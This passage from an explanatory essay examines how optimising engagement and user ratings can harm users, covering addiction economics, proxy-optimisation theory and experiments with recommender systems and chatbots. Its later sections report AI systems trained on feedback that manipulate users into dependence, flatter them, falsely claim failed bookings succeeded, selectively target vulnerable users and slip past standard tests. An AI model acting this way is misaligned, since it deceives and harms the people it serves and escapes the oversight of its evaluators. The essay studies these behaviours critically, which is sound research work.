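Moreishness depends on the app's design as well as its clips. Autoplay raises p without changing the clips, because it removes a moment when the user might have decided to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider apps that make the user choose from several thumbnails. More thumbnails give her considered self a better selection, but also make it more likely that one catches her impulsive self first. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. A company that maximises session length will tend to offer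 more thumbnails than is best for her, though Kleinberg and colleagues found a case where it would offer fewer.

### Why good intentions are not enough

This problem can arise even if the company isn't trying to make money. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it cares only about its users' benefit. It lengthens sessions because it believes longer sessions mean happier users, which would be true in the worked example if p stayed at zero. They point out that an independent programmer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user's sake would make the same mistake, because the plug-in could learn only from the same behavioural data.

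A company that cares only about advertising revenue might choose the same feed as one that wants to benefit its users but measures benefit by viewing time. Outsiders therefore can't infer a company's motives from the fact that it maximises engagement. A company could also replace advertising with subscriptions and still harm its users, if it kept using their viewing time to decide what was good for them.

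### When engagement is a good proxy

Moreish clips are often more enjoyable too. Kleinberg and colleagues include a case in which v rises along with p, so engagement is at first a good guide to the user's benefit. Suppose v starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 that p rises, with the other numbers unchanged from the worked example. When p reaches 0.5, the average session has grown from five items to six and the user's net benefit has risen from 2.5 to 3.5, its maximum. At a p of 0.75, she watches eight items and her benefit is back to 2.5. At about 0.86, she watches nearly eleven and gains nothing. A company that ran tests only in the early stages would correctly conclude that longer sessions were good for her, but the session data would not show when this stopped being true.

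To benefit the user most, the company in that example would have to settle for six items instead of nearly eleven. The loss of engagement isn't always so large. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a different model, in which a recommender system learns about a user over time, and finds that taking her benefit into account can increase that benefit substantially with almost no loss of engagement.

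Engagement can also be a misleading measure of benefit when the content isn't moreish. For example, one video might show a man how to fix a dripping tap, with a v of 4. He then has no reason to watch anything else, so his session is one item long and his net benefit is 3. A padded series on the same subject has a v of only 1.2 per episode, and he needs ten episodes on average to learn what he came for, so his net benefit is 2. The series gets ten times the engagement but leaves him worse off, although he never loses control of his viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for the user, it is either more moreish than the best one or holds her interest for longer with items of lower value.

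By the same analysis, a company can safely rely on engagement if none of its content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The feed with the longest sessions will then be close to the best one for users.

### Limits of the model

Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness isn't the same as addiction. The user in their model has fixed preferences and, however much she watches, never builds up tolerance, feels withdrawal or loses touch with her friends. Representing how use changes the user requires other models. In the clinical terms set out earlier, their user has impaired control within a session, but she doesn't keep coming back to something that harms her.

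At a p of 0.8 in the worked example, the net benefit is −1.5, and the user stays away because she can foresee that a session will leave her worse off. She doesn't need to know p or q, but she must correctly judge what a session is worth on average, and this limits her losses. A user who wrongly expects to stop in time will open the app, watch nine items and end up worse off than if she had left it alone. The company sees longer sessions and no loss of users, so it has good reason to continue. Some people presumably learn from experience to judge better, but the model understates the harm to those who don't.

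The items are also independent of one another, so a gossip clip doesn't make another gossip clip more likely. Real feeds adapt to what a user has just watched, which could make p rise during a session. The assumption that the user's interest ends all at once seems to matter less, since Kleinberg and colleagues get similar behaviour if it fades gradually.

Users can also change their behaviour to influence the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a woman who wants calm music while she works, but the app recommends an artist whose songs keep her listening for longer. If she would listen to eight songs in a row by the artist but only four calm ones, the app will keep recommending the artist unless she refuses more than half the time. She can get the calm music only by using the app less for a while. That takes foresight and self-control,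 and the people who most need to do it are those who find it hardest to stop.

### Neth's conditions for harm

Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusions depend on particular assumptions about how people use a feed. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks more generally under what conditions maximising a proxy makes things worse.

Neth describes the world as a list of features that affect how good things are. For a person with a phone, these might be amusement, sleep, work and friendship. The proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Neth starts from a theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. It states that when the proxy is at its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level. This is because otherwise the proxy could still be raised. If it were viewing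 time and the user still slept for an hour, for example, replacing part of that hour with viewing would increase it.

That isn't necessarily bad, since the missing features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to rule this out with a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or make things worse than any level you care to name. Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It doesn't guarantee any harm, because a missing feature may be unable to fall far enough to matter. It also excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail in such a world. He proposes two conditions instead:

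- Minimal Balance: in the best achievable state of the world, at least one of the missing features is above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy won't lead to the best state.
- Actual Balance: some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. If so, maximising the proxy will end up worse than doing nothing.

In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty. The best achievable state has about 3.3 units of each. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. This is a loss for anyone who started with three units of each and a small gain for anyone who started with two of each. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, so whether maximising the proxy, happiness, leaves someone worse off than before depends on where they started.

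Both conditions seem to hold for viewing time. The measure leaves out sleep, most users get some sleep, and no amount of entertainment would make up for having none. Some of the viewing is itself worthless, but this doesn't matter because the theorem requires only that the proxy rises with whatever it counts, whether or not those things are good.

It is less clear that a company could push the proxy to its maximum. A feed doesn't control when people sleep, and they can delete it. In the worked example, the user quits when her net benefit reaches zero, long before she has given up sleeping. Actual Balance doesn't determine whether she loses out by then, so we have to compare her final benefit with her starting benefit. Neth calls the drop from the starting state the actual proxy loss and the drop from the best achievable state the ideal proxy loss. When clips become more enjoyable as they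 become more moreish, her benefit starts at 2.5, peaks at 3.5 and ends at zero, so the actual loss is 2.5 and the ideal loss is 3.5.

Neth also says that his result concerns the long run. It doesn't show how much optimisation pressure is needed to cause harm. Very little of American hospitals' money depended on pain scores, and the hospitals were far from the limit that the theorem describes. Neth's argument gives good reason to expect that optimising viewing time hard enough would eventually harm people, but it can't show that any existing feed has reached that point.

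### Why satisfaction ratings can mislead

If users' behaviour is ambiguous, a company could ask them what they think, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest doing so at the end of a session. If ratings rise with session length and then start to fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A user can report in the survey that she has just wasted an hour, which her viewing time can't reveal. But her rating is still a proxy and, like a hospital survey, it comes too early to reflect later effects.

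University teaching provides unusually good evidence of this. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors for its compulsory core courses. Professors teaching the same course use the same syllabus and exams, and their students must then take more advanced courses that build on it. Carrell and West could therefore measure how much each professor improved the same students' results in the introductory course and in the later ones.

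Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in the introductory course. But those professors' students tended to do worse in later courses, and ratings were negatively related to later achievement. The calculus professor who ranked last for students' later results ranked sixth in student ratings. The students may have been honest about a course that felt clear and went well, but they hadn't yet reached the material that would show how much they had learned.

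In *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, Stroebe attributes findings like this to lenient grading. That may be true in many universities, but it doesn't explain the calculus results. The academy's professors marked the exams together, each marking the same question for every student, and they couldn't award marks for assignments they devised themselves. But they did see the exam in advance, and coaching students for it would explain both the good marks and the poor preparation for later courses.

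A chatbot can also influence the beliefs on which its rating depends. A customer who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is predicting how useful the advice will be, and much of what she knows comes from the chatbot. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an online experiment with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product.

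In the experiment, Liang and colleagues compared two chatbots they had trained, one on ratings from the end of the conversation and the other on ratings that took account of a simulated outcome. Another language model, rather than real customers, provided the training ratings. Participants initially gave the two chatbots almost the same score, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew the outcome, the score for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Liang and colleagues measured regret by whether buyers chose to keep or return the product, and found rates of 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. A company that looked only at the initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser. However, the purchases were imaginary and participants learned the outcome within minutes, so the experiment can't show how ratings change when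 an effect takes months to appear.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied delayed ratings in ordinary life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots. It asked again when their browsing or email suggested that they might have acted on the advice, for example when a booking confirmation arrived after a conversation about travel. It collected 71 of these follow-up ratings in two weeks. When participants' trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked the answer against other sources. With only eight participants, this is weak evidence about chatbot users in general, but it is consistent with the shopping experiment.

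Surveying users later doesn't remove every problem. People who have stopped using a service may never receive the survey, and those who do receive it can't easily tell how their lives would have gone without the service. Dependence makes ratings even harder to interpret, because a man who takes oxycodone to relieve withdrawal will accurately report that it helped.

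## How repeated use separates wanting from liking

Real users' preferences change with repeated use, but the model of the moreish feed treats them as fixed. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may find an evening without it lonely. A service can become harder to give up without becoming any more enjoyable, and a company that judges it by how reliably people come back will mistake this for an improvement.

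### Past use as a stock

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave economists their standard model of this change. A person's satisfaction at any moment, u, depends on how much she uses an addictive good (c), how much she consumes of everything else (y), and a stock left behind by her past use (S):

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

Using the good adds to the stock, and a fixed proportion of the stock, δ, fades away in each period:

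Rate of change of S = c(t) − δS(t)

(The full model also lets her spend money to shrink the stock faster.)

If the good is harmful, a bigger stock lowers her satisfaction from the same amount of use, which is how the model represents tolerance. But the stock also raises the extra satisfaction she gets from using a little more. If that effect is strong enough, using more today leads her to use more tomorrow, and Becker and Murphy define this as addiction. Their definition also covers beneficial addictions, such as jogging, where the stock makes her better off.

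"Strong enough" has an exact meaning in the model:

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here a is how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of using a little more, b is how steeply the harm accelerates as the stock grows, and σ is how heavily she discounts the future. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to addiction. So are people whose stock fades quickly, because each use does them less lasting damage.

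A strongly addictive good also has a tipping point. A person's use falls to nothing if it starts below that point and rises if it starts above, sometimes to a high and stable level. Becker and Murphy think this is why few people stay light users of cigarettes or cocaine for long. A temporary shock can push someone past the tipping point. They give the example of American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped when they got home, but many did not.

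### A toy example

Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to use a companion app. Her stock, S, starts at zero. If she uses the app, the evening is worth 3 − S to her and the next evening's stock is 0.5S + 1. If she doesn't use it, the evening is worth −2S and the stock halves. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if she uses the app every evening.

| Evening | Stock | Value of using | Value of abstaining | Preference for using |
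|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 1.75 | 1.25 | −3.5 | 4.75 |
| Long run | 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 |

The benefit she gets from using the app falls from 3 to 1, while her preference for using it over abstaining rises from 3 to 5. On the first evening she would have skipped it for a treat worth 4, but by the third she would turn the treat down. A company that infers the app's value to her from her choices would conclude that the value had risen by two-thirds, even though she now gets a third of the original benefit.

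She is still better off than if she had never started, because using the app is worth 1 to her every evening and never starting is worth 0. So a growing gap between choice and benefit doesn't prove that a product does harm. A product becomes harmful if it displaces something good enough. Suppose each evening with the app also takes away time with friends worth 1.5 to her. Using the app is then worth 1.5 on the first evening and −0.5 in the long run, and by the eighth evening she has lost slightly more than she has gained. She still prefers using it to abstaining, by 3.5. Quitting would be worth −4 on the first evening, −2 on the next and −8 in total, while continuing is worth −0.5 an evening, so it would take about sixteen evenings for quitting to leave her better off.

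### Whether users foresee the cost

A woman who knew all these numbers, and cared about next month as much as tonight, would never start using the second version of the app. Each use is worth at most 1.5 to her, and the stock it leaves behind reduces her satisfaction by at least 2 over the following evenings. If she considered only tonight, she would start, because she would gain 1.5 by using the app and nothing by not using it.

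Becker and Murphy assume that addicts are "rational", meaning that they look ahead. Addicts in their model can be unhappy, since a divorce or a death may have driven them to the drug, but they would be even unhappier if someone took it away. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that the model implies governments should regulate addictive goods only to the extent that users harm other people.

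Some evidence suggests that smokers consider the future when deciding how much to smoke. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per head eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Economists later tested whether people smoke less when they expect higher prices. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found the earlier results of this kind very fragile. But its own test, using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought in, showed that smoking fell after the announcement.

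But Chaloupka (1990) found in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. Makris, an economist, argues in a draft paper that consumers often don't fully know how addictive a product will be for them.

The cigarette studies mostly test whether people react to a tax rise that was in the newspaper, rather than whether they can predict how their own desires will change. To avoid the loss in the toy example, the woman would have to predict how lonely she will feel without the app after a month of using it, and she has little evidence for that prediction when the product is new. The model describes quite well how past use changes present choices, but its reassuring conclusion that addicts are doing the best they can for themselves requires more foresight than many users probably have.

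### Incentive sensitisation

In the toy example, the woman's preference for the app grows only because abstaining becomes more painful. For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of drug addiction was likewise that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an alternative in 1993, partly because cocaine is addictive despite causing only weak withdrawal, and because people often relapse months or years after their withdrawal symptoms have gone.

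In their review *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish liking, the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull that a reward and the cues associated with it exert on a person. "Wanting" is in quotation marks because, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, it can be unconscious and needn't involve any goal or expectation of pleasure.

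They argue that repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug makes the brain's dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people, and that this change, called sensitisation, can last for years after people stop using the drug. They also argue that dopamine produces "wanting" but not liking, so a vulnerable person will feel a growing pull towards the drug whether or not she enjoys it more. The pull comes in bursts when something reminds her of the drug, so a former user can feel fine for months and then relapse after walking down a particular street.

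Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and pursuing any reward, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In another experiment, researchers activated the "wanting" system by stimulating part of the amygdala whenever rats came near an electrified rod. The rats kept going back to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks still hurt them.

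People can also pursue things that give them no noticeable pleasure. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were choosing equally between them, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Another study followed drinkers for ten years. Among those who developed an alcohol use disorder, they wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

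The evidence most relevant to apps comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Some of their medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may experience strong new urges. In some patients these become compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. This shows that changing the dopamine system can make people crave an ordinary activity, but not that the activity could cause such a change without the medicine.

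### Criticisms of the theory

Some critics object that drug users often still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree, but say their theory requires only that "wanting" grows out of proportion to liking, which can happen while liking stays the same. They accept some of the blame for the confusion, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining.

Others think sensitisation may help to start an addiction, but that people later take drugs mainly to escape feeling bad. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but deny that distress is the core of the problem, since relieving it doesn't cure the addiction. Critics also point to brain scans that show fewer dopamine receptors in some addicted people, which would suggest an underactive system rather than an overreactive one. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the loss, and that the same people's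 brains often react strongly to pictures of drugs.

Theorists disagree more deeply about whether addicts are compelled to use drugs at all. Some say taking drugs is a choice like any other, because addicts can resist when the stakes are high enough. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation. A starving person can refuse food many times, but very few could refuse it every time. If the comparison is right, we can't learn much about how much control an addict has by counting the times she managed to stop.

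Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, so one would expect them to support it. Its distinction between wanting and liking has strong experimental support, but the evidence for extending the theory to gambling, food and pornography is weaker. That evidence comes largely from brain scans showing that people with these problems react strongly to related cues, and a scan taken after the problem has developed can't show whether repeated use caused the reaction. The theory was also not meant to describe everybody. According to the review, only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, so even a powerful effect on vulnerable people might produce only a modest average change in the general population.

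### Two trials of relationship-seeking chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials, with 3,534 people in total, that tested whether wanting separates from liking in people who talk to chatbots. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship with the user, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

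They did this by changing the chatbot's internal calculations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing a reply. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, to find a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that shifts the model from one style to the other. Adding it to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model, produced replies with more humour, more displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the relationship. Subtracting it produced cold, formal replies. The dose ranged from −1 to +1, with the unaltered model at 0. The researchers used a steering vector instead of instructing the chatbot to be friendly because users can talk a chatbot out of such instructions. In simulated attempts to do so, the steered model barely changed its behaviour.

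In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to emotional topics or debates about government policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About nine in ten finished. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

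The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (a positive dose) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (a negative dose). All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure in the four-week trial | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
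| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier answers |

A company that asked for ratings after the first conversation would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot. Its advantage over the relationship-avoiding chatbot shrank over the month, but that doesn't mean users stopped liking it. They got a little bored with it, and its engagingness score fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. They also got used to the relationship-avoiding chatbot, whose score rose by slightly more.

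Kirk and colleagues also let people act on their attachment. At the end, participants could finish immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left. People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but overall they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking chatbot than to a relationship-avoiding one.

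Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks didn't improve people's psychosocial health. Compared with using a relationship-avoiding one, it changed emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average benefit or harm must have been very small. It had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection either. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the relationship-seeking chatbot, but this effect faded over the month.

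The choice of topic seems to have mattered more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. But they were no worse off than people in the single-session trial; the gap arose because the policy debaters had improved. People who talked about their feelings with the chatbot may have missed a small benefit they could have got from talking about something else.

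### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and wanting (their sadness that the week's conversations were over) had gone up or down. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8%. The remaining 23.0% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign that dependency is forming.

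The 23.0% covers every version of the chatbot, and the classification depends on the direction of each change, not its size. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while her sadness rose from 10 to 13 could be in this group. The figure is therefore not a rate of addiction, or even of people who disliked the chatbot and couldn't stop using it.

The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. This increase of about 4 percentage points implies that about a fifth of those with a relationship-avoiding chatbot showed the pattern anyway. The combination closest to how people use companion apps is a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional conversations. Among people who had both, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who had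 neither.

The measure of wanting is the weakest part of this analysis. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, so some people may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than growing more attached. The measure also differs from Robinson and Berridge's "wanting", which is a pull towards a reward and can occur without any distress. Sadness at stopping is closer to the penalty for abstaining in the toy example. The rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of wanting, but it appeared only in the four-week trial. A single session with the relationship-seeking chatbot had no significant effect on people's intentions a month later.

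### What the trials leave open

Kirk and colleagues didn't test anyone for addiction by clinical criteria. They also set how much people used the chatbot and paid them for it, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would lose control of their use, use it for longer each week or neglect other things. The trial provides evidence that using the chatbot changes people, but it doesn't test whether those changes lead them to use it more.

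The four-week and single-session trials recruited from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between them. For example, the odds that someone would say goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Comparisons between doses within each trial don't have this problem. However, the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so warmth may not explain the whole difference.

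Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, at about +0.5. People liked the most relationship-seeking version less, perhaps because its displays of emotion put them off. This limits how much a company could gain by making a chatbot ever warmer, but a company that searched for the most engaging version would still stop at roughly the level that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.3.

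Kirk and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in December 2025, and it seems not to have been published in a journal or independently replicated since. Other research suggests that the results will differ between people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes another four-week trial, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it. It also describes a survey that linked attachment to both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self.

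People may also keep using AI companions for reasons that have little to do with wanting. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said they felt obliged to keep the relationship going and that their AI companions claimed to need them. Open distress may be uncommon but concentrated in a few people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found users expressing distress about their attachment in only two of the companionship transcripts it examined (2.8%), but those two contained 27 such expressions.

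## How a system trained on user feedback learns to create dependence

In Kirk and colleagues' trials, researchers chose how warm each chatbot would be, but when a company trains a chatbot on user feedback, users' reactions determine how warm it becomes. If warmth, flattery or alarm brings people back, training will make the chatbot produce more of it, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

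### The training loop

This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, repeats four steps:

1. The system acts. A chatbot sends a reply, or a feed shows a clip.
2. The user reacts by pressing thumbs-up, writing back or closing the app.
3. Software turns the reaction into a number, the reward.
4. Training adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more frequent and actions with low rewards become rarer.

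Some companies first train a second model, called a reward model, on records of past reactions to predict how users will react. They then use its predictions as the reward.

A slight user preference can have a large effect because repeated training compounds it. As an invented example, suppose one in a hundred of a chatbot's replies makes the user a little anxious, and users give these replies a thumbs-up 60% of the time, compared with 50% for other replies. If each round of training makes a type of reply more common in proportion to how often it earned a thumbs-up, the odds of an anxious reply rise by a fifth each round. Anxious replies make up about 6% of the total after ten rounds, just over half after 26 and 99% after 50. Real training is messier, but a fault that testers could reasonably ignore at the start may become common in the same way.

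This can happen without the software having any concept of addiction or anxiety. Critch and Russell point out that even "model-free" methods, which learn from past results without building a model of their surroundings, can control things they can't observe, and a user's mood could be one of them. Nobody has to intend the result either, since the same step makes both anxious replies and clear, accurate replies more common.

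### Changing the user instead of serving her

A system trained on user feedback can increase its reward by changing the user as well as by improving the service, which is what engineers usually expect. This is possible because the reward depends on who is reacting as well as on what the system does.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this mathematically. Let θ be the user's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let R(a, θ) be the reward that a user in that state gives to an action a. The total over T rounds is:

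Total reward = R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a_T, θ_T)

The user judges each action according to her state of mind at the time, which the system's earlier actions may have produced. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximise the sum of these judgements, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when she makes it.

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He gives the system 10 points each time it leaves him alone and −100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy content. But that content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points each time he sees more. Over two rounds, leaving him alone earns 20 points and converting him earns nothing. Over three rounds, the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800, because converting Bob loses points only in the first round and gains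 them in every later one.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which one action permanently changes the user. If the changed user can supply a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could, a system that optimises over enough rounds will always do best by making the change, because the later gains will outweigh any initial loss of reward, however large. A dependent user could easily meet this condition, because someone who finds it hard to stop, like the woman with the companion app, visits more reliably.

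One could object that if Bob really gets 100 points' worth of satisfaction each time, converting him is good for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a point means the same to Bob before and after the change, and it's unclear how anyone could check. The original Bob also can't protect himself by giving conspiracy content a much lower score, because the converted Bob could raise his own score in response.

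A case mathematically identical to Bob's can involve a change that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has exercised she wants more nudges. The system has an incentive to change users in whatever way increases its reward, which can lead them to exercise regularly or to become addicted.

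### Racketeering

A system can also make itself more necessary by giving people new problems. Critch and Russell call this racketeering, although the systems in their stories do it without a plan. They describe systems doing this either by making the user less capable or by raising what other people expect of her.

Their email helper drafts replies and privately explains its suggestions to the user. When Julia invites the user to a party at eight, the helper suggests accepting but arriving at nine, because the user is seeing Kevin until half past eight. It adds that there is no need to mention Kevin, since Julia might be jealous or offended. The helper earns a reward whenever the user sends its draft, and users send more of its drafts when they are nervous, so over time it adds more warnings about who might take offence.

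The helper's users start keeping secrets and worrying about how they write. As blunt messages become rare, people also become easier to offend, so the warnings, exaggerated at first, become more accurate. A user who gives up the helper then has a real problem she didn't have before. In the story, the makers wish they had asked people how they felt about their email, as well as counting how often they used the product.

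The diplomatic mediator in another of their stories is rewarded for engagement. It settles small disputes, which relieves the officials involved, while the agreements between their governments grow so complicated that the governments can't manage them without it. A third story is about a company's software rather than a chatbot. The software tests different settings and keeps those that attract more users. It finds settings that lead users to cause each other problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, and one gets an outside body to audit the company, but the software is too opaque for the auditors to prove anything.

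All three stories are fiction. In practice, racketeering would be hard to tell apart from usefulness, because people also rely on tools that solve problems they already had. One test would be to take the email helper away from some users for a few months and compare them with similar people who never used it. If the former users found email harder than the others did, the helper would have created some of the need it was meeting.

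### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports running the training loop on language models with simulated users. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which scored its replies from 1 to 10. Training then treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The researchers repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

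They tested four settings:

- Therapy: users described a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or violence, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and to leave out the consequences.
- Booking: users wanted a ticket, a table or a hotel room, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of going.
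- Advice: users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to omit the risks, so more of them did it.
- Politics: users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, which means winning positive feedback in ways that harm or mislead the user. It appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one about three times the size of the Llama model, also became more harmful after the same training.

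In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed these users with others who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background notes and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned more reward than treating all users the same way, because the two groups rewarded different responses. The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or easily led, but the model also learned to target them when the notes omitted this description.

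Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often barely changed after training. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the scores were the same as the original model's. This would be expected if the model gives harmful replies only when a user seems vulnerable, since a general test contains few such users. The mitigations Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective.

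The researchers also had one of the trained models write private reasoning before each reply. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes endorsed deceiving users for their benefit. Other research has found that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so these justifications may not be evidence of intent.

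### What the simulation leaves out

No real users took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of it were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool kept failing, and users who took the harmful action in the advice setting had a good experience and gave higher scores afterwards. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify users who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how common such people are.

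The study also provides little evidence about how dependence develops, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the vulnerable users were vulnerable from the start. The advice setting comes closest to changing the user, because the chatbot gets more reward by getting her to do something that affects her later ratings. Williams and colleagues preferred "gaming" to the existing term "feedback tampering" because "tampering" suggested a deeper and more lasting change, such as to the user's preferences.

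Other studies provide some of the missing human evidence. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment and Kirk and colleagues' trials, both from 2025, also involved real people, but neither team trained its chatbots on those people's feedback. In the same year, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had been trained using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and had made the model flatter its users. To connect these findings, researchers would need to train a chatbot on real people's feedback and follow those people for months, which would be expensive and, in a setting like therapy, hard to justify ethically.

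### A companion app that optimised engagement

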